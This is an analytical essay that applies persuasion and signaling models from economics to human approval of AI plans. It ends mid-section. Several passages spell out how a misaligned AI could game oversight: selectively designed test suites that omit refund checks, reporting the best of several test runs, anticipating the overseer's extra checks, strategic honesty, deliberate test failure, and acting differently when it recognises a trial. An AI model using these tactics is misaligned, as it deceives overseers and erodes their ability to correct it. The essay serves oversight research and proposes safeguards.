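# When a human overseer's approval is evidence about an AI's values: persuasion and signaling models

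## The question, the models and the measure

In human oversight of AI, people review what an AI system does or proposes, and approve, correct or refuse it. Developers rely on it in training, where raters score a model's answers, and in use, where an engineer approves an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Each approval also serves as evidence about the system. When reviewers keep approving its work, people conclude that the system is probably sound. How far that conclusion holds depends on how information passes from a party who knows more to a party who has to decide. Economists have modeled such exchanges since the 1970s.

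Much of the optimism about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the values their developers intend, rests on approvals of this kind. Nobody expects the first attempt to get those values exactly right, but Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, gave a well-known reason why a near miss might be good enough. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control. A corrigible AI may know its overseer's preferences only roughly, but it can still work out that the overseer would want that rough version to become more accurate. So it helps with its own correction, and its successors come closer to the intended values. Christiano compares this to a broad basin of attraction, where a system that starts anywhere on the slopes ends up at the same bottom.

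In practice, the slope comes from human feedback, which moves an AI towards the intended values only if overseers approve good behaviour more readily than bad. If they approve a well-presented bad plan as readily as a good one, their feedback gives no basis for correction. Christiano recognised part of this danger. He wrote that an AI that accepts correction only because correction serves long-term values it shares with the overseer becomes an adversary as soon as those values diverge slightly. He expected better of an approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by predicting how happy the overseer would be with each, because predicting that a person will object to a deception is easier than devising the deception. That may well be true of an agent built to make this prediction honestly, but it is little help to an overseer who judges a proposal from outside without knowing which kind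 of AI produced it.

In his reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that engineers will run out of visible faults to fix in an AI before they have fixed the important ones. He compares them to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The shipbuilder will soon fix the leaks and the drag, and after that no lake test will reveal how the hull behaves in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, engineers train away each bad behaviour they notice without knowing whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass the tests. Once the visible faults are gone, overseers would approve nearly everything they see, whether or not the AI's values are right.

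### One plan and one overseer

In a simple example, an AI that maintains a company's payment software proposes a change to it, and an engineer must approve or refuse the change. The AI is the *sender*, the party that knows more and chooses what information the other party gets. The engineer is the *overseer*, or receiver. The *state* is the fact that matters but that the overseer cannot see directly, which here is whether the change is good or bad.

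Before receiving any information, the overseer puts the probability that the change is good at p = 0.4, the *prior*. The loss from a bad change would be three times the gain from a good one, so approving is worthwhile only if this probability is at least t = 0.75, the *approval threshold*. Because the prior is below this threshold, the overseer refuses without further information.

Now the AI submits a test report. Good changes pass this test 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. Out of a hundred such proposals, 40 are good, and 36 of those pass; 60 are bad, and 6 of those pass. Of the 42 that pass, 36 are good, so after seeing a pass the overseer should put the probability that the change is good at 0.86. This is the *posterior*, the overseer's belief after updating on the information by Bayes' rule. It is above the threshold, so the overseer approves.

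Suppose instead that the AI ran five such tests, each passing or failing independently, and showed the overseer a single pass if it had one. Practically all of the 40 good changes would produce at least one pass, but so would about 25 of the 60 bad ones. The posterior probability that the change is good is now 40 out of 65, or 0.62, and the overseer should refuse the change. The overseer sees the same report in both cases, but the AI's *information policy*, the rule that fixes which message or evidence it gives in each situation, is different. An overseer who sees only the report and assumes the AI ran one test will put the probability at 0.86 instead of 0.62.

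### Four families of model

Economic models of such exchanges attribute preferences to the sender, but they can be applied to an AI without settling whether it really has any. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an agent whose choices are coherent and stable behaves as if it were maximising some objective, and "AI preferences" can serve as shorthand for that pattern of behaviour. Below, an AI is *aligned* if this pattern fits what the overseer wants and *misaligned* if it does not. The families of models differ in what, if anything, keeps the sender from saying whatever wins approval.

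In costly signaling, expense deters false signals. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with a job market in which employers see schooling but not ability. Suppose an able worker is worth 10 to an employer and a less able one 0, and each unit of schooling costs the able worker 1 and the other 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with six units, the able worker gains 4 by studying and the less able worker would lose 2. Only the able worker studies, so employers can infer ability from schooling even though the schooling taught nothing. Economists call this outcome *separating*. When both types behave alike, the outcome is *pooling*, and the receiver learns nothing. The workers separate because schooling costs them different amounts. If it cost them the same, any schooling worthwhile for one would be worthwhile for the other. For an AI, the counterpart would be a step by which an aligned system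 loses little and a misaligned one loses a lot, such as giving up permissions that only the misaligned system planned to use. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates game theory for machine-learning researchers, that a small charge on messages can improve communication for this reason.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who hold *verifiable evidence*, which they can withhold but cannot forge. Suppose a plan has a safety grade of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the AI can either prove the grade or stay silent. If it always stayed silent, the overseer would assume the average, 2.5, so an AI with a 3 or a 4 does better by showing its grade. Silence then suggests a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 also shows its grade, and silence comes to mean a 1. The overseer's suspicion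 of silence is therefore enough to reveal every grade. The argument requires the overseer to know that the AI has the evidence and can show it without effort or expense. If the AI might have no proof, silence no longer establishes that the grade is 1. Bergemann and colleagues apply the same idea to ability. A weak AI cannot pass an evaluation, but a capable one can fail on purpose, so a pass is verifiable evidence of ability, while a failure could come from either.

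Checking a report is not enough to make it verifiable in this sense. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example. A doctor knows that a risky treatment will help 40% of patients, and asks an AI how the need for it relates to an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so this report, like the true one, agrees with everything the doctor knows. The doctor then treats the whole of the larger group, none of whom needed it. If each patient rightly treated counts as 1 and each wrongly treated as −1, the average payoff across all patients is 0.4 under the true report and −0.6 under the false one.

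*Cheap talk* removes the restraints altogether: messages carry no penalty, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information if the two parties' interests are close enough. Suppose the right budget for a project is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the AI knows it. The AI would always like the overseer to spend an amount d more than is right. If the overseer took exact figures at face value, the AI would add d to each. The AI therefore cannot credibly report exact figures in equilibrium, a situation in which neither party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. It can still credibly make a coarse statement such as "the low range" or "the high range". In Garrido-Merchán's statement of the theorem, the number of ranges the AI can credibly distinguish is the largest whole number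 N for which 2dN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 leaves three ranges, a bias of 0.1 leaves two, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only one, so the messages carry no information. The formula does not depend on the length of the messages, so in this model an AI with the wrong aims cannot make up for them by explaining itself at greater length. Even when the parties have identical aims, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them.

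In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender has a power that the cheap talker lacks, called *commitment*. Before learning the state, the sender chooses an information policy that the receiver knows and the sender cannot depart from. The receiver then updates correctly on every message. Averaged over all the messages the sender might send, the posteriors must equal the prior, so no policy can raise the receiver's belief every time. Within that limit, the sender can make its messages as imprecise as it likes, and the gain can be large. In the standard example, a prosecutor wins more convictions than there are guilty defendants. Similarly, a perfectly rational overseer who knows exactly how the AI chooses its reports can still approve many bad plans, because each approval was the best decision on the information available.

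### How the models reached AI

Early on, an economist new to AI alignment asked on an internet forum about the field whether Bayesian persuasion might describe the problem of learning from a persuasive AI, and whether anyone had tried it. The replies were sceptical, and their objections still hold. One reader doubted that a person facing a capable AI would keep updating by Bayes' rule. Another pointed out that the persuasion model assumes the sender is truthful and only chooses which truths to reveal, whereas with AI the harder task is to get the truth in the first place.

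Both objections concern the size of the *capability gap*, the AI's advantage over the overseer in knowledge, search, or influence on how the overseer reasons. The classic models allow for the advantage in knowledge. The five tests in the payment example add an advantage in search, because the AI could search for a favourable result without the overseer seeing how long it had searched. None of the four families covers influence on the overseer's reasoning, because each assumes that the receiver draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

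Economists and computer scientists took up the question in earnest in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about which family of models fits. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend the persuasion model to whole conversations and argue that a developer commits to a policy by fixing a model's weights and deploying it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes a similar argument about training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers people prefer, and the paper treats shaping a model's words in this way as designing a persuasive signal rather than as idle talk. Training may well fix a policy, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model also requires the receiver to know that policy, and hardly any chatbot users could say when the chatbot leaves things out.

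In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI cannot commit and may lie, as long as what it says is consistent with what the human already knows. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, the human designer instead commits to a schedule of rewards or permissions, and the AI responds with reports and actions.

A result from the persuasion literature suggests that an overseer may gain little from an AI's advice, even under favourable assumptions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a human who answers a list of yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each right answer. An AI that wants as many yeses as possible advises the human. This is close to the position of an overseer reviewing a set of plans when the AI wants all of them approved. The human knows the AI's policy and makes no reasoning errors. Even so, when the AI uses the policy that is best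 for itself, the human's expected score is at most 1.5 times what it would be from the prior alone. If the questions are independent, the human gains nothing from the AI's advice.

### What an approval might show

The engineer's approval of the payment change might be evidence for three different claims: that the change is good, that the AI's values are good, and that the engineer would still agree after reflection. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for one can be much stronger than the evidence for another.

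An aligned AI can propose a bad change by mistake, and a misaligned AI has a strong incentive to propose good changes while its permissions are small and its overseers are watching. In the example, a single honest test report raised the probability that the change was good from 0.4 to 0.86. But if aligned and misaligned AIs would have proposed equally good changes and reported the test equally honestly, the resulting approval does not change the engineer's opinion of the AI. The analysis therefore needs two priors, p for the probability that the plan is good and λ for the probability that the AI is aligned.

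Agreement after reflection matters because the overseer's present judgment may be mistaken. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) makes this point against the hope that corrigibility is enough. Overseers may avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who confirm what they already think. They may also misjudge unprecedented situations, such as receiving messages that an AI has optimised for persuasion. An AI that faithfully follows such an overseer's approval will reproduce these distortions. Gillen uses human psychology to describe a more deliberate version. Somebody who models a mentor well enough to know the mentor's blind spots can avoid everything the mentor would notice and still pursue things the mentor would reject on reflection. An AI that did this could win the overseer's sincere approval every time, even though the overseer would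 withdraw each approval on reflection.

The weight the claim about reflection deserves depends partly on whether people can be wrong about their own values, which is a philosophical question. Dai's argument assumes they can, and someone who denies this will not accept that the overseer has strayed from any true values. But part of the worry stands without that assumption. It is a factual question whether this engineer would still say yes after another week with the AI's unselected test results and a colleague paid to argue the other side. An approval given in ten minutes, based on a summary the AI wrote, may be weak evidence about the answer.

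### The measure

Most of what follows turns on the claim about values, and for that claim the strength of an approval comes down to two numbers. Let a be the chance that an aligned AI wins the overseer's approval, and b the chance that a misaligned AI wins it. These *approval rates* cover the whole path from the choice of proposal, through the way the AI presents it, to the overseer's decision. Among many AIs of which a share λ are aligned, a fraction λa are aligned and win approval, and a fraction (1 − λ)b are misaligned and win approval. The probability that an approved AI is aligned is therefore

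λa / (λa + (1 − λ)b).

The same thing is easier to use in the form of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × a/b, where the prior odds are λ/(1 − λ).

The factor a/b is the *likelihood ratio of approval*. When it equals 1, approval is not evidence about the AI's values. The further it rises above 1, the more strongly approval indicates that the AI is aligned. For example, an overseer might start undecided, with λ = 0.5, and approve aligned AIs nine times out of ten.

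| Misaligned AI's approval rate, b | Likelihood ratio, a/b | Posterior that an approved AI is aligned | Share of all AIs that win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 95% |

In each successive row of the table, the overseer approves more often and learns less from each approval. The mix of AIs is the same in every row, but someone who saw only the approval rate rise from 50% to 95% might think the AIs were becoming better aligned. In the bottom row, an approval is slight evidence that the AI is misaligned, because the only AIs this overseer refuses are aligned.

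Since a is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so a/b cannot exceed 1/b. This bound is probably the most useful result in the theory for a working overseer. Making an aligned AI's case clearer or better documented acts on a, and even a = 1 gives a ratio of only 1/b. If a misaligned AI would be approved half the time, approval can at most double the odds, which takes an overseer from 0.5 to 0.67. To get from 0.5 to 0.99, the overseer needs a ratio of 99, and so needs good reason to think that a misaligned AI would win approval at most about once in a hundred tries. An overseer who starts at λ = 0.1 needs b to be roughly one in nine hundred to reach 0.99.

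An overseer therefore needs to ask both how convincing the AI's case is and how convincing a misaligned AI could have made its own case to the same person with the same time and tools. Nobody observes b directly, so overseers have to estimate it from tests, past failures or argument, and they will often be unsure. When they are, they should average b itself and not the posteriors. An overseer who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 should use 0.55. With a = 0.9, that gives a posterior of 0.62, lower than the 0.69 from averaging 0.90 and 0.47 from the table. Averaging the posteriors gives too high a figure because approvals of misaligned AIs come mostly from the cases in which the overseer is easy to fool.

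### A hundred approvals

Repeated approvals could make up for a weak ratio if they were independent. An approval in the second row of the table has a ratio of 1.8, so a hundred of them would have a combined ratio of 1.8 to the hundredth power, or about 3 followed by 25 zeros. The overseer would then have almost no reason to doubt an AI with a long clean record.

The reckoning fails because the approvals are not independent. For a run of approvals the correct ratio is

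(a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × (a₃/b₃) × …

where b₂ is the chance that a misaligned AI wins the second approval *given that it has already won the first*, and so on down the line, and likewise for a. Suppose that success depends on a settled manner of presenting things, which either works on this overseer or does not, and that 90% of aligned AIs and 50% of misaligned AIs have a manner that works. The first approval has the familiar ratio of 1.8. But an AI that has won once has shown that its manner works, so it will win again whatever its values are. Every later factor is 1/1. After a hundred approvals the ratio is still 1.8 and the posterior is still 0.64.

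Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. Let q be the probability that a misaligned AI has some method that works on this overseer every time. Then a misaligned AI wins any number of approvals in a row with probability at least q, so the likelihood ratio of the whole run in favor of alignment cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 0.1 and the overseer starts at even odds, the overseer's posterior probability that the AI is aligned never rises above 0.91, however many approvals the record holds. Past a certain length, further approvals mostly confirm that whatever the AI does keeps working.

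There are good reasons to expect strong dependence between approvals of AI systems in particular. A deployed model answers every request from the same weights, so a trait that wins over one reviewer is also present for the next, and all copies of the model share the same values. Training on human preferences also selects for whatever wins approval in general. Adding reviewers does not solve this problem if they all read the same material, because they may correct each other's mistakes but still have only the information in that material. *The Compliance Gap* uses information theory to argue that even a perfectly rational reader cannot recover from an AI's text any part of its behaviour that leaves no trace there.

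Repetition helps when each round gives a misaligned AI a new chance to fail. For example, the overseer can choose the evidence instead of the AI, use a different method of checking, or test the AI in a situation where its earlier trick is useless. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to place an AI in many test environments without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI's memory is imperfect and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either slips up eventually or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. In the second case, the overseers get the conduct they wanted, but their approvals are no evidence about the AI's values, because b has risen to equal a.

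## When the AI is bound to a known way of informing

Of the four families of model, Bayesian persuasion gives the overseer the best basis for judgment, because the overseer knows the AI's information policy and receives every result unaltered. Few people who review an AI's work do so under conditions this favorable. But an AI that cares only about winning approval can choose a policy under which even an overseer who reasons perfectly gains nothing from what it reveals.

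### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers the two mistakes equally bad, so her threshold for convicting is a 0.5 probability of guilt. She and the prosecutor both start with a probability of 0.3. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and by law he must report the full outcome.

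The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every hundred if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Out of a hundred defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge puts the probability of guilt in those cases at exactly one half and convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

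An AI that wants its plans approved can do the same. In the payment example, 40 of every 100 proposed changes are good and the engineer's threshold is 0.75. Suppose the AI writes the test suite, the engineer reads it, and a build system that the AI cannot touch runs the tests and publishes the result. Suppose 13 of the 60 bad changes are bad only in how they handle refunds. A suite that tests everything except refunds passes the 40 good changes and those 13. The engineer can see that the refund tests are missing but still approves all 53 changes, because 75.5% of them are good. If one more change were bad only in how it handled refunds, 54 would pass, the share of good changes would fall to 74%, and the engineer would refuse them all.

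### The ceiling on approvals

The prosecutor cannot get beyond 60% because the judge's posteriors must average to her prior. As Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, a receiver who expected the message to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. Economists call a spread of posteriors that obeys this rule *Bayes plausible*. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other limit, so any Bayes plausible spread can result from some information policy.

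The AI can therefore choose which beliefs it wants the overseer to end up with, then work out a test that produces them. In the payment example, it would choose 0 and 0.75. If a share A of cases ends at 0.75 and the rest end at 0, the average belief is 0.75 × A. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives A = 53.3%. A quarter of the cases that end at 0.75 are bad changes, so the test has to pass all the good changes and 13.3 of every 60 bad ones, or 22%.

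The general result follows in the same way. Take any prior p below the threshold t, and let A be the share of plans that win approval. Each approval needs a posterior of at least t, and no refusal can leave a posterior below 0, so the average posterior is at least A × t. Since that average must be p,

A ≤ p/t.

The AI reaches this ceiling only if every approval leaves the overseer's belief at exactly t and every refusal leaves it at 0. The overseer then approves all the good plans and a fraction p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) of the bad ones. If p is at or above t, the AI does best to reveal nothing, because the overseer will then approve every plan.

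You can also read the answer off a graph of the AI's payoff against the overseer's belief, from 0 to 1, that the plan is good. This works for payoffs of any shape. For an AI that gets 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the graph is a single step that jumps from 0 to 1 at t. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step, then runs along the top. The string's height at the prior is the most the AI can get, and the AI should aim for the beliefs where the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. Here the string climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance t, so its height at a prior p below t is p/t.

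The line formed by the string is called the *concave closure* of the graph, and the method is called *concavification*. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, trace the method to work by Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns on repeated games.

The graph also shows how much the AI's best strategy depends on the decision being a yes or a no. If the AI's reward were instead the square of the overseer's belief, full disclosure would earn it 1 in 40 of every 100 cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.4. Silence would earn 0.4 squared, or 0.16, so the AI would do best to reveal everything. If the reward were the square root of the belief, full disclosure would still earn 0.4 but silence would earn 0.63, so the AI would do best to reveal nothing. If the reward were proportional to the belief, the AI would be indifferent.

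To aim for the edge of the step, the AI has to know roughly where that edge is. Little considers it a serious requirement that the sender have a good idea of both the receiver's prior and the threshold. Small errors usually do little harm, though. An AI that knows only that t lies between 0.74 and 0.76 can aim for 0.76 and win 52.6% of the time instead of 53.3%. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that slight ignorance of the receiver's preferences does little damage except in special cases. One exception is a job candidate hoping for a long-term contract, which the recruiter would grant only if completely certain that the candidate is qualified. If the recruiter likes long contracts even slightly less than the candidate supposed, no evidence will secure one, and the candidate's expected payoff drops from 0.5 to below 0.1.

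### What the overseer gets out of it

Under the AI's best policy, the overseer approves every good plan, so a refused plan is certainly bad. An approved plan is only just likely enough to be good for the overseer to accept it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern holds well beyond their courtroom example. When an optimal policy leads the receiver to the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right. When it leaves the receiver uncertain, the receiver is almost always indifferent between two actions.

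From outside, that pattern can look like integrity. An auditor who reviewed the refused changes would find that the engineer was right to refuse each one, and that the AI's own test had exposed the fault. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells certain buyers that a model is not for them, because his honesty makes the remaining buyers more willing to pay. An AI that volunteers the faults of its worst plans may be doing the same thing.

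The engineer gains nothing from the AI's best test. If each good change approved counts as 1 and each bad one as −3, the test's 40 good changes and 13.3 bad ones add up to zero, the same as refusing everything. The honest test from the earlier example passed 36 good changes and 6 bad ones, for a gain of 18. The engineer is therefore worse off with the AI's test than with the honest one, even though the AI's test approves more good changes.

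Approval may even be evidence that the AI is misaligned here. Suppose both kinds of AI propose equally good changes, but an aligned AI designs a test that reveals everything. Out of every hundred changes, the overseer approves only the 40 good ones from an aligned AI, but approves 53.3 from a misaligned AI. The likelihood ratio of approval is 40/53.3, or 0.75, which equals the threshold. An engineer may then learn more about the AI from the missing refund tests than from the pass.

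Overseers can recover some of the lost value by committing in advance to a rule for approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver can promise to take the action the sender likes least whenever any doubt remains, the sender may as well reveal everything. A milder promise also helps. If the engineer announces a bar of 0.95 and keeps to it, the AI's best test passes the 40 good changes and only 2.1 bad ones, and the engineer gains about 34. The promise is hard to keep because once the engineer is faced with a change whose posterior is 0.8, it is worth approving.

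A cap on approvals can have a similar effect. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) studies a sender who prefers any given action to fit the facts. With two states and two actions, a tighter constraint on the receiver forces such a sender to reveal more. An engineer who could approve only 40 of every hundred changes would then approve the 40 good ones. With more than two states, the result fails, and a constrained receiver may do worse.

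A judge who is indifferent between approving and rejecting would benefit from even a little more information, but in the engineer's example a second check helps only if the AI has not planned for it. Suppose the check never fails a good change and catches half of the bad ones. If the AI did not expect it, the check removes 6.7 of the 13.3 bad changes and leaves the engineer with a gain of 20. If the AI knew about the check when it designed its test, it would loosen the test until 26.7 bad changes passed. The check would catch half of them, and the engineer would again have 40 good changes, 13.3 bad ones and a gain of zero.

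### Closer aims can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender can tell a receiver either more or less as their aims come closer together. In the payment example, lowering the engineer's threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 brings the engineer's aims closer to the AI's. The engineer now approves at a posterior of one half, so the AI passes 40 bad changes along with the 40 good ones. The engineer approves 80 changes in a hundred, and each pass is weaker evidence that the change is good. The AI reveals less here because a receiver who already leans the sender's way needs less persuading. But closer aims also make disclosure more rewarding, because the receiver uses the facts more as the sender would wish.

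Their lobbying example shows this other effect. A politician wants to set a policy at the level the facts support, somewhere between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of that level and a fixed, extreme policy above 1. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the facts have more than half the weight, and no study if they have less. How extreme the fixed policy is doesn't affect this choice, because the lobbyist suffers that part of the loss whatever the study finds.

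In cheap talk, by contrast, a constant wish for a bigger budget was enough to make every message imprecise. How much a committed AI discloses depends on how much its preferred decision changes with the facts. It could want far too much spending on every project and still find it best to report every figure exactly, so an overseer cannot take full disclosure as a sign that the AI wants nearly what the overseer wants.

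### Many questions at once

Yachbes and Tardos extend the prosecutor's problem from one decision to many. In their model, a human answers a list of yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that wants yeses. With a single question and a prior of 0.3, this is the prosecutor's case. A judge who always acquits without hearing evidence is right 70% of the time, and hearing the prosecutor's evidence doesn't improve that, since the judge is then right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants in every 100. Independent questions likewise bring the human no gain, because the AI can treat each one as a separate prosecution.

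When the answers are related, evidence about one question is also evidence about others, so the AI can no longer tune each message separately, and the human may gain something. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human's score still cannot exceed 1.5 times what the prior alone would give. For each question, they count one point if the human is right and one point if the human says yes. Exactly one of these happens when the true answer is no, and both or neither happen when it is yes. The human's expected score plus the AI's expected number of yeses therefore cannot exceed the number of questions plus the expected number of true yeses, so the more yeses the AI gets, the lower the human's maximum score.

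The last step is to show that the AI can always get many yeses. Yachbes and Tardos use a simple trick. The AI draws a decoy list of answers at random from the prior and shows the human the true list and the decoy, unlabelled. Each is equally likely to be the true one, so wherever at least one list has a yes, the human should think a yes at least as likely as a no, and in the model the human then answers yes. The AI's best policy must get at least as many yeses as this trick, which implies that the human's score is at most halfway between the score from the prior alone and a perfect score. Guessing from the prior already gets at least half of the answers right, so the human's score is at most 1.5 times the score from the prior alone.

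Nobody yet knows how close to 1.5 the ratio can come. The example with the highest ratio in the paper has six questions and only six possible lists of answers. From the prior alone, the human expects to get 3.1 answers right. The AI names two of the lists and reveals that the truth is one of them, with equal odds, pairing the lists so that together they have many yeses. The human then says yes to 5 questions on average and gets 3.9 right, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. If the six answers were independent, with the same individual probabilities, the AI would get 5.8 yeses on average and the human would stay at 3.1 right. The relation between the answers therefore loses the AI 0.8 yeses and gains the human the same number of right answers.

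Weak relations between the questions help the human very little. If each possible list is at least 98% as likely as it would be under independence, the human can gain at most 2 extra right answers in a hundred. An overseer reviewing largely unrelated plans should expect almost no help from a committed AI that wants them all approved. However, a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad in the model, but not for the payment engineer.

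### Whether an AI counts as committed

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible if others believe the actor will follow through. The ability to commit can matter even to a party with nothing to hide. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game between an attacker and a defender in which an AI learns the defender's type, and the defender does worse than it would without the AI. The AI cannot credibly promise silence, because once it knows the defender's type, it has a reason to disclose it. If the AI could bind itself in advance to say nothing informative, the defender would no longer be worse off.

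*Information Bargaining* (2025) breaks commitment in persuasion into three steps: the sender chooses an information policy before it knows the state, tells the receiver what the policy is, and then follows it. The fixed weights that Collina and colleagues count as a commitment ensure that the policy is chosen in advance and followed, but they do not reveal it to the overseer.

The overseer also can't determine the policy by inspecting the weights. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses software agents that make commitments by showing one another their source code, and notes that this is a problem when nobody can fully inspect the code or when someone can change it afterward. AI models have both problems. Even if the weights stay the same, a new instruction, tool or stored memory can change what the model discloses.

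Published test protocols are a better case. Kamenica and Gentzkow say their assumption suits settings such as drug trials, whose designers must file the protocol with the regulator before gathering any data, and trial versions of software, which customers can judge for themselves. For an AI, the counterpart would be a protocol that fixes the tests, the pass mark and the number of runs before the AI's plan exists, with results from a machine the AI cannot alter.

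The AI doesn't have to report every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the overseer knows which test the AI chose, and the AI can withhold the result but not forge it, the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who picks which outcome to disclose can produce the same posteriors, because the receiver takes this selection into account. This can work even if the sender might have been unable to run any test, but only if disclosing nothing leads to the sender's worst outcome. An overseer who wants these results to apply therefore has to refuse approval whenever the AI offers no evidence.

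*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) adds that a commitment outcome can be achieved without commitment only if it involves no randomness and the overseer approves every plan they would clearly approve if fully informed. The test suite without refund tests meets both conditions.

As a reply in the economist's forum thread pointed out, the model leaves no room for false reports. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than this one, so p/t is also the highest approval rate an AI can get by lying, as long as the overseer understands how the AI behaves and updates correctly. An approval rate above p/t is therefore a warning sign. Suppose the engineer believes that 40% of changes are good and requires 75% confidence to approve one, which limits approvals to about 53%, but has approved 80 of the last hundred. If the 40% is right, at least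 half of those 80 were bad. Either the AI's changes are better than the engineer thought or the engineer has misjudged how the AI reports on them.

The thread's remaining doubt is whether the overseer updates correctly. Little cites research in which a committed sender may get its way every time when receivers update wrongly. With such an overseer, nothing would keep the approval rate at or below p/t, though a rate above p/t would still show that something had gone wrong.

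Another objection in the thread was that the model needs a list of all possible states of the world, which nobody could draw up. For a single approval, the list can be as short as "good" and "bad". Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a more general solution, which is to define the state as the most informative result that any available test could give. The mathematics still works under this definition, but the analysis leaves out any fault that no available test could reveal.

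The other objection was that developers choose the AI's reward, so they could penalise it for withholding information. A reward like the squared belief is a milder version of the same idea. Both depend on truthful reports. If the AI can lie and gets more reward as the overseer grows more confident, it has an incentive to call all its plans excellent. A penalty for withholding information works only if someone can tell that the AI has left something out.

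In Little's view, commitment is unlikely to explain much political persuasion and is a stretch as a model of most conversation between people. He finds it more plausible when someone commissions a study whose result the audience is sure to see, or sets up a lasting institution that shapes later reports. The same distinction seems right for AI. A test protocol fixed in advance can count as a commitment, but an AI's own explanation of its plan should not, even though both involve the same weights.

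### Learning the policy from its record

An overseer who cannot read the AI's policy may still learn enough about it from past cases. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, study a receiver who sees neither the sender's policy nor whether it binds in a given case. Before any decision, a trusted certifier supplies a sample of past recommendations, each paired with the true state, which was revealed later. The sample can be enough because the receiver's best decision depends only on how often each recommendation occurs with each state, regardless of how the recommendations were produced. But the sender must have no influence over the sample, and the system must behave in use as it did in the sample. An AI that can tell a trial from real work could violate the second condition even if its weights stay the same.

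Their guarantee also needs a margin, meaning that following the recommendation must be clearly right, not just barely right. The policy that is best for the AI leaves no margin. If the engineer has records of 107 changes that passed, and 80 of them turned out to be good, the rate is almost exactly 75%, but sampling error allows anything from about 67% to 83%. More records would narrow the range but never settle which side of the threshold the true figure is on.

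An AI whose overseer has to learn its signaling policy from experience has some reason to use fewer signals. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) models a receiver who infers the sender's policy from repeated interactions. The paper's bound on the sender's loss from this inference grows with the number of signals and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct. In its example of a public safety alert, the policies that did well used fewer signals than the policy that is best when the receiver already knows it.

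Before relying on the persuasion model, an overseer should find out who chose the test, and whether they chose it before anyone knew how this plan would do. The overseer should get the result and the number of runs directly from the system that ran the test. Any record of past recommendations should come from cases that the AI did not select and could not recognise as trials. The overseer should also check what the protocol leaves out and estimate how many bad plans could pass because of it. The payment engineer could tolerate at most 13 in a hundred.

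## When the AI can depart from what it announced

Few approvals rest on a protocol that the AI cannot change. More often, the engineer reads the AI's own account of a change, which the AI wrote after learning how good the change was and was free to write however it chose. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk is the right model for advice from a language model, because the AI gives its advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. How much such advice can convey depends on how far the AI's aims are from the overseer's.

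### How precise a biased AI can be

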